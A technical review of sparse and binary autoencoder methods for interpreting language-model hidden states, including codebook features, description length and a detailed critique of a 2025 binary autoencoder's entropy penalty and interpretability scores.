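The vectors $a_i$ form the ordinary dictionary. Each $b_{ij}$ is what units $i$ and $j$ add when both are active, and each $c_{ijk}$ is what units $i$, $j$ and $k$ add when all three are active. The weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are learned, and setting both to zero gives a normal SAE.

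Suppose the unit for "star" has the vector (1, 0, 0), the unit for "coffee" has (0, 1, 0), and the decoder adds (0, 0, 1), a direction for brands, when both units are 1. The decoder then produces (1, 1, 1), which no weighted sum of the two original vectors can equal.

A dictionary with 16,000 units has about 128 million pairs, too many for each to have its own vector. PolySAE therefore compresses the code into a shorter list of numbers, squares and cubes some of them (64 is typically enough), and maps the results back to the size of the hidden state. All pairs and triples of units share these few patterns of interaction. On GPT-2 Small, this adds about 3% more parameters.

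Koromilas and colleagues tested the decoder on four language models, up to Gemma 2 2B in size, with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. Reconstruction stayed about the same, but probing F1 rose by about 8% on average. The strength of the learned interactions was almost unrelated to how often units were active together (a correlation of 0.06), so the products do more than record which features co-occur. Adding the interaction directions to the model's hidden states steered its output towards the combined meaning.

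The drawback is that a unit no longer stands for one direction. In the example, switching on "coffee" adds (0, 1, 0) if "star" is off and (0, 1, 1) if it is on, so a unit's effect depends on which other units are active. Even when a unit is active alone, its direction can change with its value, because the sum over pairs includes each unit paired with itself. That term grows with the square of the unit's value, while the linear term grows in proportion to it. A binary code would avoid this second problem, since an active unit's value is always 1, but the interactions between different units would remain.

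*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) makes a bolder claim about interactions, that networks store both which concepts are present and how they combine. Claflin trained a TopK autoencoder with 50,000 units on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, together with a factorisation machine, a model that predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs and from products of pairs of inputs. Training the two jointly lowered the reconstruction error by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162, and roughly halved a measure of how much the reconstruction distorts OpenLLaMA's predictions.

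Most of this improvement came from the weighted sum, which alone reduced the distortion by 50.9%. The products alone reduced it by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. A linear decoder already computes a weighted sum of units, so one matrix could replace both the decoder and this weighted sum if they receive the same code. The large gain is therefore weak evidence for nonlinear combination, and may have more to do with how well the original autoencoder was trained.

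The products were also hard to interpret. Claflin trained a second autoencoder on them, with 7,500 units, and found that the text that activated its units most strongly was mostly words such as "that" and closing brackets. Claflin selected one unit because it responded to differences in formality and emotion. This unit affected formal and emotional words in a way that was not simply additive ($p = 0.027$), but its role was not apparent from the text that activated it most strongly.

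## Codebooks and rounded codes, 2023 to 2025

Nearly all the designs described so far give each active unit a strength. In a discrete code, a unit can take only a few values, at the extreme just 0 and 1. Two groups began training autoencoders with 0/1 units in 2025. Other researchers had already built discrete codes into the language model itself, rounded the values of trained SAEs, or classified texts by which units were on.

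### Codebooks inside the language model

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, changed the language model instead of training an autoencoder on a frozen one. They gave parts of the model a codebook, a learned list of typically 10,000 vectors. When such a part produces an output $x$, the model compares its direction with that of every codebook vector $c_i$, picks the set $S$ of the $k$ most similar ones, and passes on their sum instead of $x$:

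$$\cos(x, c_i) = \frac{x\cdot c_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i\in S} c_i$$

Every chosen vector has a weight of 1, so this is a binary code with $k$ active units. Suppose the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and $k$ is 1. The output (1.2, 1.7) has cosine similarities of 0.58, 0.82 and almost 1 with these vectors, so the model replaces it with (0.6, 0.8). It would replace (12, 17) with the same vector, because cosine similarity does not depend on length.

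The group placed codebooks either on the attention heads (the attention mechanisms that run in parallel within a layer) or on the MLPs. This makes the contributions to the residual stream discrete, while the stream itself stays continuous. They then fine-tuned the whole model on next-token prediction, with an extra loss term for the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Without that term, the codebook vectors could grow very long, since their length does not affect which ones the model selects. A straight-through estimator handles the discrete choice by updating only the selected vectors.

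Very little information fits through a codebook. A choice of 8 vectors out of 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits and a choice of 100 at most 804, while a vector of 1,024 numbers needs 4,096 bits even at only 4 bits per number. The group measured the cost in a 24-layer Pythia model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles:

| Codebooks on | Vectors chosen | Next-token loss | Next-token accuracy |
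|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| every attention head | 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| every attention head | 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| every MLP | 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| every MLP, output split into 16 parts | 64 per part | 2.57 | 48.5% |

With eight vectors per head, the model predicted about as well as a 160-million-parameter model without codebooks. It also ran at about half its normal speed or less.

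These results depend on retraining the language model. When the group froze the model and trained only the codebooks, accuracy fell from about 46% to 31%. It fell to 28% when they trained the codebooks on reconstruction error alone, as is done with an SAE. They did not tune these versions thoroughly. The codebooks therefore describe a model retrained to use them, and the original model may compute things differently.

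To check the vectors against known features, Tamkin and colleagues generated sequences from a machine with 100 states, each with a two-digit name and ten possible successors. They trained a small transformer to predict the digits. When each codebook could pass on only one vector, some vectors came to stand for single states and others for a state plus the digit after it. There are 686 such combinations, far more than the 128 neurons in an MLP layer. As detectors of states, the vectors had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall. Swapping in another state's vectors at the MLP layers shifted the predictions almost entirely to those for the other state. However, only 64% of the transitions generated by this one-vector version were valid, compared with 97% for the original model. Allowing 128 vectors at a time brought this back to 96%, but the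 group analyzed the one-vector version.

They also steered language models towards topics. They looked for vectors that were active on more than half the tokens of some text, kept those that seemed to follow a topic, and switched them on at every token while the model generated text. In a small model that writes children's stories, eight dragon vectors raised the share of stories mentioning dragons from 2.5% to 65%. In the Wikipedia model, they used 18 football vectors. When each replaced one of the eight vectors chosen from its codebook, mentions of football rose from 7.5% to 47.5%. When copies of each football vector replaced all eight, mentions rose to 95%. This stronger intervention does more than switch a vector on, because eight copies add up to a vector eight times as long and replace everything else those heads would have contributed.

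### Description length

A codebook fixes the number of bits in advance. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, instead judge an ordinary SAE's code by how many bits it needs. They imagine sending a friend the codes for many hidden states, along with the decoder that turns the codes back into approximate hidden states. The description length is the total number of bits sent. They need to send the decoder only once, so its share becomes negligible over many hidden states. Among codes that reconstruct hidden states equally well, they prefer the one with the shortest description length.

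For a dictionary of $D$ units, an upper limit on the description length is

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to say which unit is active and $B$ is the number needed for its strength. Take a code with 16 units, two of them active, with strengths 2.1 and 0.7. Naming one unit out of 16 takes 4 bits. If the strengths are rounded to one of eight levels, each takes 3 bits, and the whole code takes 2 × (4 + 3) = 14 bits. A binary code with the same two units takes 8 bits, and one with a third active unit takes 12, still less than the code with strengths. Description length therefore allows a fairer comparison of sparse and binary codes than L0 does.

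An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 units, about 65 of them active, needs 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token if each active unit takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 to identify it. The strengths account for 455 of these bits, about a third. Sending GPT-2's 768 coordinates directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, but this comparison favours the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one unit for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that it needs 13,993 bits, but their formula yields about 2,006, which is still more than the SAE needs.

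The 7 bits in this example are an assumption. To find how much precision is enough, the group rounded the values of trained autoencoders more and more coarsely until the error exceeded a set tolerance. For autoencoders trained on the MNIST digits, about 5 bits per active unit (32 levels) were enough. Rounding to that precision changed the squared error by about 0.0001, and the tolerance was 0.0150. The test measured reconstruction error on images, so it doesn't settle how coarsely one can round the code of a language model before the model's predictions get worse.

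Among the MNIST autoencoders with equal error, narrow dictionaries with many active units learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones with few active units learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. Dictionaries between these extremes gave the shortest descriptions, and their vectors looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

Description length can also penalise some of the feature splitting that L0 rewards. Suppose two on/off features are each present 10% of the time, independently of each other. A dictionary with one unit for each has an L0 of 0.2. A dictionary with three units, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", has an L0 of 0.19, so it looks better by that measure. If an efficient scheme encodes each unit separately, a unit that is on with probability $p$ costs

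$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. The two-unit code then costs 2 × H(0.1) ≈ 0.94 bits, and the three-unit code costs 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) ≈ 0.95, slightly more. If the features almost always occur together, with both present 9% of the time, the three-unit code costs only 0.60 bits, and a separate unit for the combination is worth having.

A short code can still be unreadable, as any compressed computer file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a person can understand each unit without knowing which others are active. A linear decoder meets this requirement, but a decoder that multiplies units together does not. One drawback of their standard is that using it means training many autoencoders and comparing them afterwards. They suggest adding the entropy of the code to the training loss instead, and one of the binary autoencoders of 2025 does something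 similar.

### Classifying texts by which units are on

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reduced the code of a whole text to zeros and ones. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, including an instruction-tuned version of the larger one, and the Gemma Scope SAEs whose L0 was closest to 100. For each text, they summed each unit's values over all tokens, then set the sum to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise. A logistic regression predicted the text's label from these binary values.

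The total depends on how strongly a unit is active and on the length of the text, so a unit can be active and still get a final bit of 0. For example, a unit with the value 0.9 on a single token gets a 0, while a unit with the value 0.5 on three tokens gets a 1.

The tasks included detecting toxic messages in several languages, spotting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. The group compared the binarised units with the hidden state of the last token and with a bag of words, which represents a text by its word counts, weighted towards rarer words. The binarised units reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) above 0.8 and usually beat both alternatives. Features from the middle layers tended to work best, and the 9-billion-parameter models averaged above 0.85.

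The SAE units did not always outperform the hidden states. On multilingual toxicity with the 9-billion-parameter base model, the two were nearly tied at layer 20, with 0.794 for the SAE units and 0.792 for the hidden states. At layer 9, the hidden states scored higher, 0.772 to 0.759.

Gallifant and colleagues found that binarising all the units worked about as well as the best alternative that kept strengths, which used only the 50 strongest units on each token. Binarising after selecting the strongest units could reduce performance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried the same threshold on 60 datasets, but applied it to each unit's highest value in the text instead of its total. They found that binarised units did worse than units with strengths. They also point out that Gallifant and colleagues gave the SAE probe information from every token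 but gave the hidden-state probe information from only the last, so some of the SAE probe's advantage may come from pooling the tokens.

### What the strength of a unit can carry

Knowing which units are on seems to be nearly enough for many classification tasks, but explaining a model's computation requires more. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that one must show that a unit is active exactly when a concept is present, and also either explain why it is as strongly active as it is or show that the strength makes no difference. The paper tests whether strength matters by replacing each value inside a model with either a typical low value or a typical high one and measuring the loss on the task.

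Strength matters most when no single direction represents a quantity. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently, and so would dog breeds with one direction each, because only one breed is present at a time.

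Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for irreducible features. If hidden states lie on a circle, an SAE could rebuild them from two vectors, but both would usually have to be active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours many vectors spread around the circle, with neighbouring vectors similar to each other. So the group clustered the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the hidden states from one cluster at a time and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Few other clusters were as easy to interpret, and the group could not tell whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

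Mistral 7B also uses its weekday circle. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it answered 31 of 49 correctly. The researchers moved the hidden state for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. GPT-2 also has the circle, but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly.

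An ordinary SAE can reach every point on a circle with four units pointing right, up, left and down, by adjusting the strengths of two neighbouring units. In a binary (0/1) code, the same four units give only eight directions. A binary code can also have one unit for each position, and seven would be enough for the days of the week. But if hidden states filled the whole circle, seven evenly spaced units would misplace some of them by up to 26 degrees, and halving that error would take twice as many units. Switching on the units for two neighbouring days gives a sum that points halfway between them but is 1.8 times as long as either, so it is not their average.

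Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle of days and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of equal length in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

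When they moved the hidden state around the circle at layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. This looks more like seven separate states than one continuous quantity, and a binary code with a unit for each day would suit it well. (Moving it at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother change.)

Such a code would still lose information about uncertainty. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the hidden state stayed close to the direction of one of the two days but moved towards the centre as the prompt became less certain. When the two days were equally likely, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt was certain. An SAE can represent this shift by lowering the strength of the unit for that day. A binary code needs extra units for "possibly Monday"; otherwise it records only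 the day. Weekdays are also a favourable case for binary codes because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, to future work.

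## A binary autoencoder trained to lower entropy, 2025 and 2026

An L1 penalty or a TopK limit applies to one hidden state at a time, so neither prevents the same few units from being active on most tokens while thousands of others are never active. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to eliminate both dense and dead units by penalising the entropy of the code across a batch of hidden states, an idea close to one Ayonrinde and colleagues had suggested. The entropy of a real-valued code with thousands of units is extremely hard to compute, so they made every unit 0 or 1. They released the design in September 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026.

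### An encoder without a bias

The code and the reconstruction are

$$z = \Gamma(W_{enc}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

where $\Gamma$ is a step function that gives 1 for zero or more and 0 for anything negative. By default there are four times as many units as dimensions, so 8,192 for Llama 3.2 1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 dimensions. The decoder bias represents a background that hidden states have in common.

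The encoder has no bias, so multiplying a hidden state by a positive number multiplies every pre-activation by that number and changes none of their signs. Two whole hidden states that share a direction, such as (1.2, 1.7) and (12, 17), therefore get the same code and the same reconstruction, as they would with the codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues. This is at odds with one argument Cho and colleagues make for binary units. They suggest that some features share a direction and differ only in their distance from the origin, and that their design can tell these apart where an SAE has difficulty.

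A unit without a bias can still respond to how strong a feature is relative to the rest of the hidden state. Suppose every hidden state contains a common direction $c$ at strength 10 and a feature $f$ at strength $a$, where $c$ and $f$ are perpendicular unit vectors. An encoder row of $f - 0.15c$ gives a pre-activation of $a - 1.5$, so the unit switches on when the feature's strength reaches 1.5. The common direction supplies the $-1.5$, which would otherwise come from a bias.

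One such unit records only whether the strength is above or below the threshold, so recording more levels takes several units. To represent four strengths, 0 to 3, the encoder needs three units with equal dictionary vectors that switch on at 1, 2 and 3. Eight levels take seven units. Two units with vectors of length 1 and 2 could express the numbers 0 to 3 in binary, but the first unit would have to be on at strengths 1 and 3 and off at 2. The encoder can't do this because a linear reading crosses zero only once as the strength rises.

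### Training with the sigmoid's slope

Training uses a straight-through estimator that replaces the step's slope with that of the sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$:

$$\frac{\partial \Gamma}{\partial x} := \sigma(x)\,\big(1-\sigma(x)\big)$$

This is 0.25 at zero, about 0.2 at a distance of 1 and 0.007 at a distance of 5. (The formula as published needs some charity. The English paper prints $x(1-x)$, which is negative for any pre-activation above 1. 趙, 楊 and colleagues (2026), in *二値化スパースオートエンコーダ*, the group's Japanese conference paper, print $\Gamma(x)(1-\Gamma(x))$, which is always zero if $\Gamma$ is the step. Both name the sigmoid in the text.)

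Unlike ReLU and TopK, this method gives a gradient to units that are off. For example, if a unit has a pre-activation of −1 and the dictionary vector (1, 0), and the reconstruction misses the hidden state by (0.3, 0.4), the error has length 0.5. Raising the unit's value slightly would shorten the error at a rate of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Multiplying this by the sigmoid's slope of 0.2 gives 0.12, so gradient descent raises the pre-activation. A ReLU unit with the same pre-activation would get no gradient. Cho and colleagues attribute the reduction in dead units to the entropy penalty, but the sigmoid's slope may contribute as much.

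The example also shows how the made-up slope can mislead. The sigmoid's slope extrapolates from a tiny change in the unit's value, but a binary unit can only be on or off. If the unit switches on, the error becomes (−0.7, 0.4), whose length of 0.81 is greater than before. Training may later correct this by shortening the dictionary vector. The JumpReLU estimator described earlier instead accounts for the full size of the jump.

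### The entropy penalty

The loss has three terms:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert \;+\; \alpha_e \sum_i h(p_i) \;+\; \alpha_c \sum_{i \neq j} \big|\mathrm{cov}(z_i, z_j)\big|$$

The first term is the average reconstruction error over a batch of $n = 512$ hidden states. In the second, $p_i$ is the share of the batch on which unit $i$ is on, and $h$ is the unit's contribution to the entropy. The third penalises pairs of units that tend to switch on together or to exclude each other. Both weights default to $10^{-7}$, and the entropy term is left out for the first quarter of training.

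These weights matter more than their size suggests, because the entropy can reach 1,000 bits while the reconstruction error ends up between 0.001 and 0.01. Even then, the entropy term adds at most 0.0001 to the loss.

Cho and colleagues print the entropy of a unit as

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p$$

This omits the second term of the entropy formula given earlier, $-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which covers the off state. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but a unit that is on half the time scores 0.5 by the printed formula. The difference changes which units are cheap:

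| Share of inputs on which the unit is on | Printed formula (bits) | Full formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.066 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 37% | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 0.081 |

The full formula penalizes a unit that is on 99% of the time as much as one that is on 1% of the time. The printed formula penalizes the first unit only about a fifth as much as the second. The printed penalty also peaks for units that are on 37% of the time, so it pushes any unit that is on more often than that towards being on all the time.

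The published material does not show which formula the group used. The appendix refers back to the printed formula wherever it describes an entropy calculation, and the Japanese paper prints the same formula again. The group planned to release the code only when the English paper was accepted.

Neither formula penalises dense units as such. There is some sense in this, because in a binary code the labels "on" and "off" are interchangeable. Reverse the sign of a unit's encoder row and of its dictionary vector $d$, add $d$ to the decoder bias, and the reconstructions stay the same, since

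$$z\,d + b = (1-z)(-d) + (b + d)$$

A unit that was on for 99% of tokens is now on for 1%. The full formula correctly gives both versions the same value.

A bigger difficulty is that entropy and sparsity can favour opposite arrangements. Suppose one unit is active per token on average (an L0 of 1). The full formula gives a total of 8.1 bits for 100 units that are each on for 1% of tokens, 4.7 bits for ten units at 10%, and 2 bits for two units at 50%. At a fixed L0, the penalty is therefore lowest when a few units account for all the activations. But it also pushes any unit that is on for less than half of the tokens to be on less often, which is presumably how it makes the code sparse. Only the reconstruction error favours using many rare units instead of a few common ones.

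### What the covariance penalty misses

The entropies of single units add up to the entropy of the whole code only if the units are independent. Otherwise the sum is too high. For example, two units that are always on together are counted twice, though the second adds no information. The covariance term is meant to prevent this, and for a pair of 0/1 units, zero covariance implies independence.

Zero covariance between every pair of units does not imply independence among three or more. For example, suppose the first two units are independent fair coins and the third is on when exactly one of them is on (their XOR). The code is then (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 0), each a quarter of the time. Any two of the units are independent, so the covariances and the penalty are zero, and the full formula gives 3 bits. But the first two units determine the third, so the code has only four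 equally likely values and holds 2 bits.

The covariance penalty also discourages the only way this encoder can represent strength along one direction. The three units from earlier switch on at strengths 1, 2 and 3, so any token that activates the third also activates the other two, which makes their covariances positive. If strengths 0 to 3 are equally likely, the units are on 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, and their individual entropies add up to 2.6 bits, although their joint entropy is 2 bits.

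### Recovering a known entropy

Cho and colleagues checked the estimate on artificial data. They drew $r$ perpendicular directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions. To make each vector, they tossed a fair coin for each direction and added up those that came up heads, so each vector holds $r$ bits. They generated 65,536 vectors for each value of $r$ from 0 to 512 (in powers of two) and trained autoencoders with between one and 16 times as many units as dimensions.

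The estimates were close to $r$ at every width. When the group removed the entropy and covariance penalties, the estimates were moderately too high. In a run with two directions and no penalties, the reconstruction error fell first while the entropy stayed high for a long time. The entropy then suddenly dropped almost to zero, and both kept oscillating. With the penalties, both fell steadily together.

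If the autoencoder used one unit per coin, the printed formula, which omits the off state, would give $r/2$, and every point on the group's logarithmic plot would be too low by a factor of two. This result means that either the calculation included the off state or the trained codes used more units than necessary. Two units per coin, one for heads and one for tails, would give exactly 1 bit by the printed formula, but their covariance would be strongly negative.

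The test is also as favourable to the method as it could be, because the artificial features are binary, perpendicular and independent. A dataset in which some coins depended on others, as in the XOR example, would have tested the covariance term harder. Cho and colleagues also tried a version with a real model, using random sequences built from two tokens and hidden states from layer 12 of Llama 3.2 1B. A sequence of $r$ tokens holds $r$ bits, but a single hidden state may retain fewer, so $r$ is only an upper limit on the bits in the hidden state. They say this version is not a strong benchmark.

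### Entropy by layer and with more examples

The group then used the estimate to study how much information hidden states carry. They took 262,144 texts of at least 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection, and recorded Llama 3.2 1B's hidden states at token positions 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 1,024. They trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of layer and position.

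At each layer, the entropy rose with position and then levelled off. Deeper layers levelled off later and at a higher value, though always below 700 bits. Cho and colleagues interpret the ceiling as a bandwidth, meaning that each layer can hold only so much information about the preceding text, and anything beyond that overwrites or distorts what is already there. They suggest a connection with language models' known tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt.

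Deeper layers may well hold more information, since attention has had more chances to bring it in from other tokens. But the entropy estimate also depends on how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden states, and the loss measures error in absolute terms. If the hidden-state vectors in one layer are twice as long, the same relative error counts twice as much there, and the loss favors using more bits to reduce it. In the group's compression results, the squared error rose from 0.016 at layer 5 to 0.092 at layer 14, even though the reconstructions matched the original directions more closely, which suggests that deeper hidden states are longer. Some of the rise in entropy may therefore come from the vectors' greater length.

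A second experiment tested in-context learning, in which the prompt contains solved examples of a task. The model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 examples in the prompt. The experiment used the hidden state of the final colon, just before the answer. With more examples, the prompts were longer and the model classified more sentences correctly, yet the entropy fell. Cho and colleagues conclude that in-context learning works by removing information that is irrelevant to the task, contrary to the usual view that the model learns something new from the examples.

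The drop in entropy is compatible with that conclusion but does not establish it. After eight examples, the next token will almost certainly be "positive" or "negative", whereas with no examples it could be any of many words. The hidden states would be more alike after eight examples whether the model had discarded information about the review or had only learned the format of the answer. An intervention that restored the missing information and lowered the model's accuracy would be better evidence.

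### Burstiness and compression

An SAE's strengths show which of the active units matter most for a token. Binary units have no strengths, so Cho and colleagues rank them by how far each one is from its average $\bar{z}_i$ over many tokens, a quantity they call burstiness:

$$\beta_i = \log_2 |z_i - \bar{z}_i|$$

Suppose three units are on for 2%, 90% and 30% of tokens, and the code for one token is (1, 0, 0). The distances are 0.98, 0.90 and 0.30, so the first unit ranks highest. The second comes next even though it is off, because it is usually on. Ranking by distance is the same as ranking by surprise, because the probability of a unit's current state is 1 minus its distance. A more distant state is less likely and therefore, in information theory, more informative.

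The same idea gives a method for compressing hidden states. For each token, the method stores only the units that are not in their usual state, which are those whose distance from their average exceeds 0.5. In the example, the usual states are (0, 1, 0), and units 1 and 2 differ. Flipping those two recovers the code, from which the decoder reconstructs the hidden state.

On Llama 3.2 1B, this reduced 16,713 MB of hidden states to between 141 and 178 MB, or about 1%. The compressed sizes include the autoencoder, whose two matrices would take up 134 MB at four bytes per weight, leaving only about 7 to 44 MB for the codes. The percentage is hard to check because the appendix lists a sample of 117,864 vectors, which would take up only 966 MB before compression at four bytes per number.

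The reconstructions were not very accurate. Their cosine similarity with the original hidden states was 0.68 at layer 5 and 0.82 at layer 14, or angles of about 47 and 35 degrees. Reducing the penalty weights to $10^{-9}$ raised these values to 0.75 and 0.86 but made the files larger. Cho and colleagues attribute the low similarity to radial distortion, meaning errors in the vectors' lengths, but cosine similarity does not depend on length, so the vectors' directions must be wrong. They list the remaining reconstruction error as a limitation and present compression only as a possible application.

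### Scoring units with ComSem

To test whether the units are interpretable, Cho and colleagues devised a procedure called ComSem, short for "common semantics". It uses only words, because the group did not trust language models to handle the many activation strengths they must read and predict in simulation scoring. For each token, the ten units with the highest burstiness count as active. A language model, either GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini, sees five tokens on which a unit is active, together with their sentences, and names what they have in common. It then judges whether that description fits up to eight other tokens on which the unit is active. The score is the share of times it answers yes.

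One unit from layer 14 was active on "look", "gazing", "peeking" and "glanced". Its description, "verbs of visual attention or perception", scored 0.875. The description of a unit for body parts scored 1. Another unit was active on the letters "em" in "trembled" and in "lem me", a misspelling of "let me". Its description, "tokens related to trembling or shaking actions", scored 0, although a person can see the pattern at once. Cho and colleagues point out that language models often struggle with spelling.

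ComSem tests a description only on tokens where the unit is active, so it measures recall and ignores false positives. If the description of the first unit had been just "verbs", it would have fitted every token in the test. To discourage such broad descriptions, the prompt includes instructions to give the most specific term and not to use answers such as "words", but the score does not penalise them.

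The test text was BookCorpus, a collection of novels, and the published examples often feature the same characters, Megan, Mason, Noah and Emma. A narrow sample can make a unit look more specific than it is. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe a unit that seemed to be about making bombs, based on its strongest examples in a public dataset. When researchers wrote more varied prompts, the unit was even more active on a username containing "bombay".

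### More units, with lower scores

The group compared its design with several SAEs of the same width. They trained all of them on the same 6.6 million hidden states per layer, for 200 passes through the data. A unit counts as active here if it was among the top ten for enough tokens to be tested. The scores in the table come from GPT-4.1-mini and are averages over all active units.

| Model and layer | Binary: active units | Binary: score | TopK: active units | TopK: score |
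|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 5 | 3,012 | 0.422 | 3,531 | 0.439 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 9 | 4,675 | 0.370 | 3,179 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 11 | 5,464 | 0.360 | 3,417 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 14 | 6,120 | 0.324 | 2,702 | 0.389 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 20 | 9,308 | 0.308 | 3,234 | 0.402 |

From layer 9 on, the binary autoencoder has many more active units than TopK, but their average score is lower. Multiplying the number of active units by the average score gives a rough total. At layer 11, this total is about 1,970 for the binary autoencoder and 1,500 for TopK, so the extra units more than make up for the lower average. At layer 5, TopK is ahead on every measure.

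Cho and colleagues state in their abstract that their design produces the largest number of interpretable units, but at layer 5 it produces 2,249, against 2,614 for TopK. A unit counts as interpretable if its score is above zero, so one yes in eight is enough. Cho and colleagues also claim the most fully interpretable units, but the column for units with a perfect score contains the average scores by mistake.

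The group argues that the average is lower because the binary autoencoder also finds subtle features that are hard to put into words. As evidence, they plotted the hidden states on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar ones close together. Hidden states that activate a high-scoring unit formed clusters, while those that activate a low-scoring one were scattered. But a unit that matched no feature would also have a low score and scattered hidden states, so the maps don't show whether a low-scoring unit represents a subtle feature or noise.

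Cho and colleagues also show that the binary design comes out ahead on both counts once they drop its low scorers. At layer 11, its best 3,500 units average 0.574 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, compared with 0.452 for all 3,417 active TopK units. They did not trim the other designs. Removing just the TopK units that scored zero would leave 2,684 units with an average of 0.575, which is no worse. The binary design would still have about 800 more units at that level, a real but more modest advantage. At layer 14, the same treatment gives TopK 2,004 units at 0.56, while the binary design's best 3,970 average 0.50. (For the larger Llama model, the trimmed results list 6,805 interpretable units among the 5,700 that the group kept, so at least one number there is wrong.)

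Choosing units by their scores also inflates the average. With eight test tokens, a unit whose description is right half the time will score anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7 by luck. Keeping the best 64% of units favors those that scored high by luck, so their average would be lower on new tokens.

The SAEs in the comparison were simpler than the published designs. The TopK version, with $k = 15$, lacked the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues used to revive dead units. The model labelled "Gated" was a ReLU with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and an L1 penalty on the strengths. It lacked the separate gate that was meant to correct shrinkage. At layer 5, it had 17 active units out of 8,192.

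The counting method also favours the binary design. For the SAEs, the ten active units are those with the largest raw values, so units that typically have high values are selected repeatedly. Burstiness favours rare units, which spreads the ten places over more of the dictionary. Cho and colleagues recognised the problem and tried rescaling each unit of the ReLU autoencoder to the same average and spread. This raised the number of active units from 1,914 to 3,161 at layer 9 but lowered it from 2,065 to 744 at layer 11. They did not report results for a rescaled TopK autoencoder, which would have been the more interesting comparison.

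All these results come from two small models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The group cites limited computing power and leaves larger models to future work.

### Are dense units a fault?

Cho and colleagues regard a dense unit as several features merged into one. Their plots of how often units are active show a long tail of frequent units for the SAEs and almost none for the binary design. If these plots define "active" by burstiness, as the Japanese paper does, the absence of dense units partly follows from that definition. A unit that is on for 95% of tokens would count as active only when it is off, and one that is on for 30% would rarely rank in the top ten when rarer units are on.

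Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the usual average over units can mislead, because a few dense but unreadable units hardly affect it. If 995 readable units are each on for 0.1% of tokens and five unreadable ones are each on for 40%, the average looks excellent, yet a typical token activates one readable unit and two unreadable ones. The group therefore explored weighting each unit's score by how often the unit is active. ComSem's averages are not weighted this way.

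Something in the language model's hidden states seems to produce dense units. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense units (those active on more than 10% of tokens) from the hidden states and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense units. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary units, the new SAE again had dense units. Longer training did not get rid of them either. Cho and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that SAEs have a density problem, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue that the units should not be dismissed as training noise.

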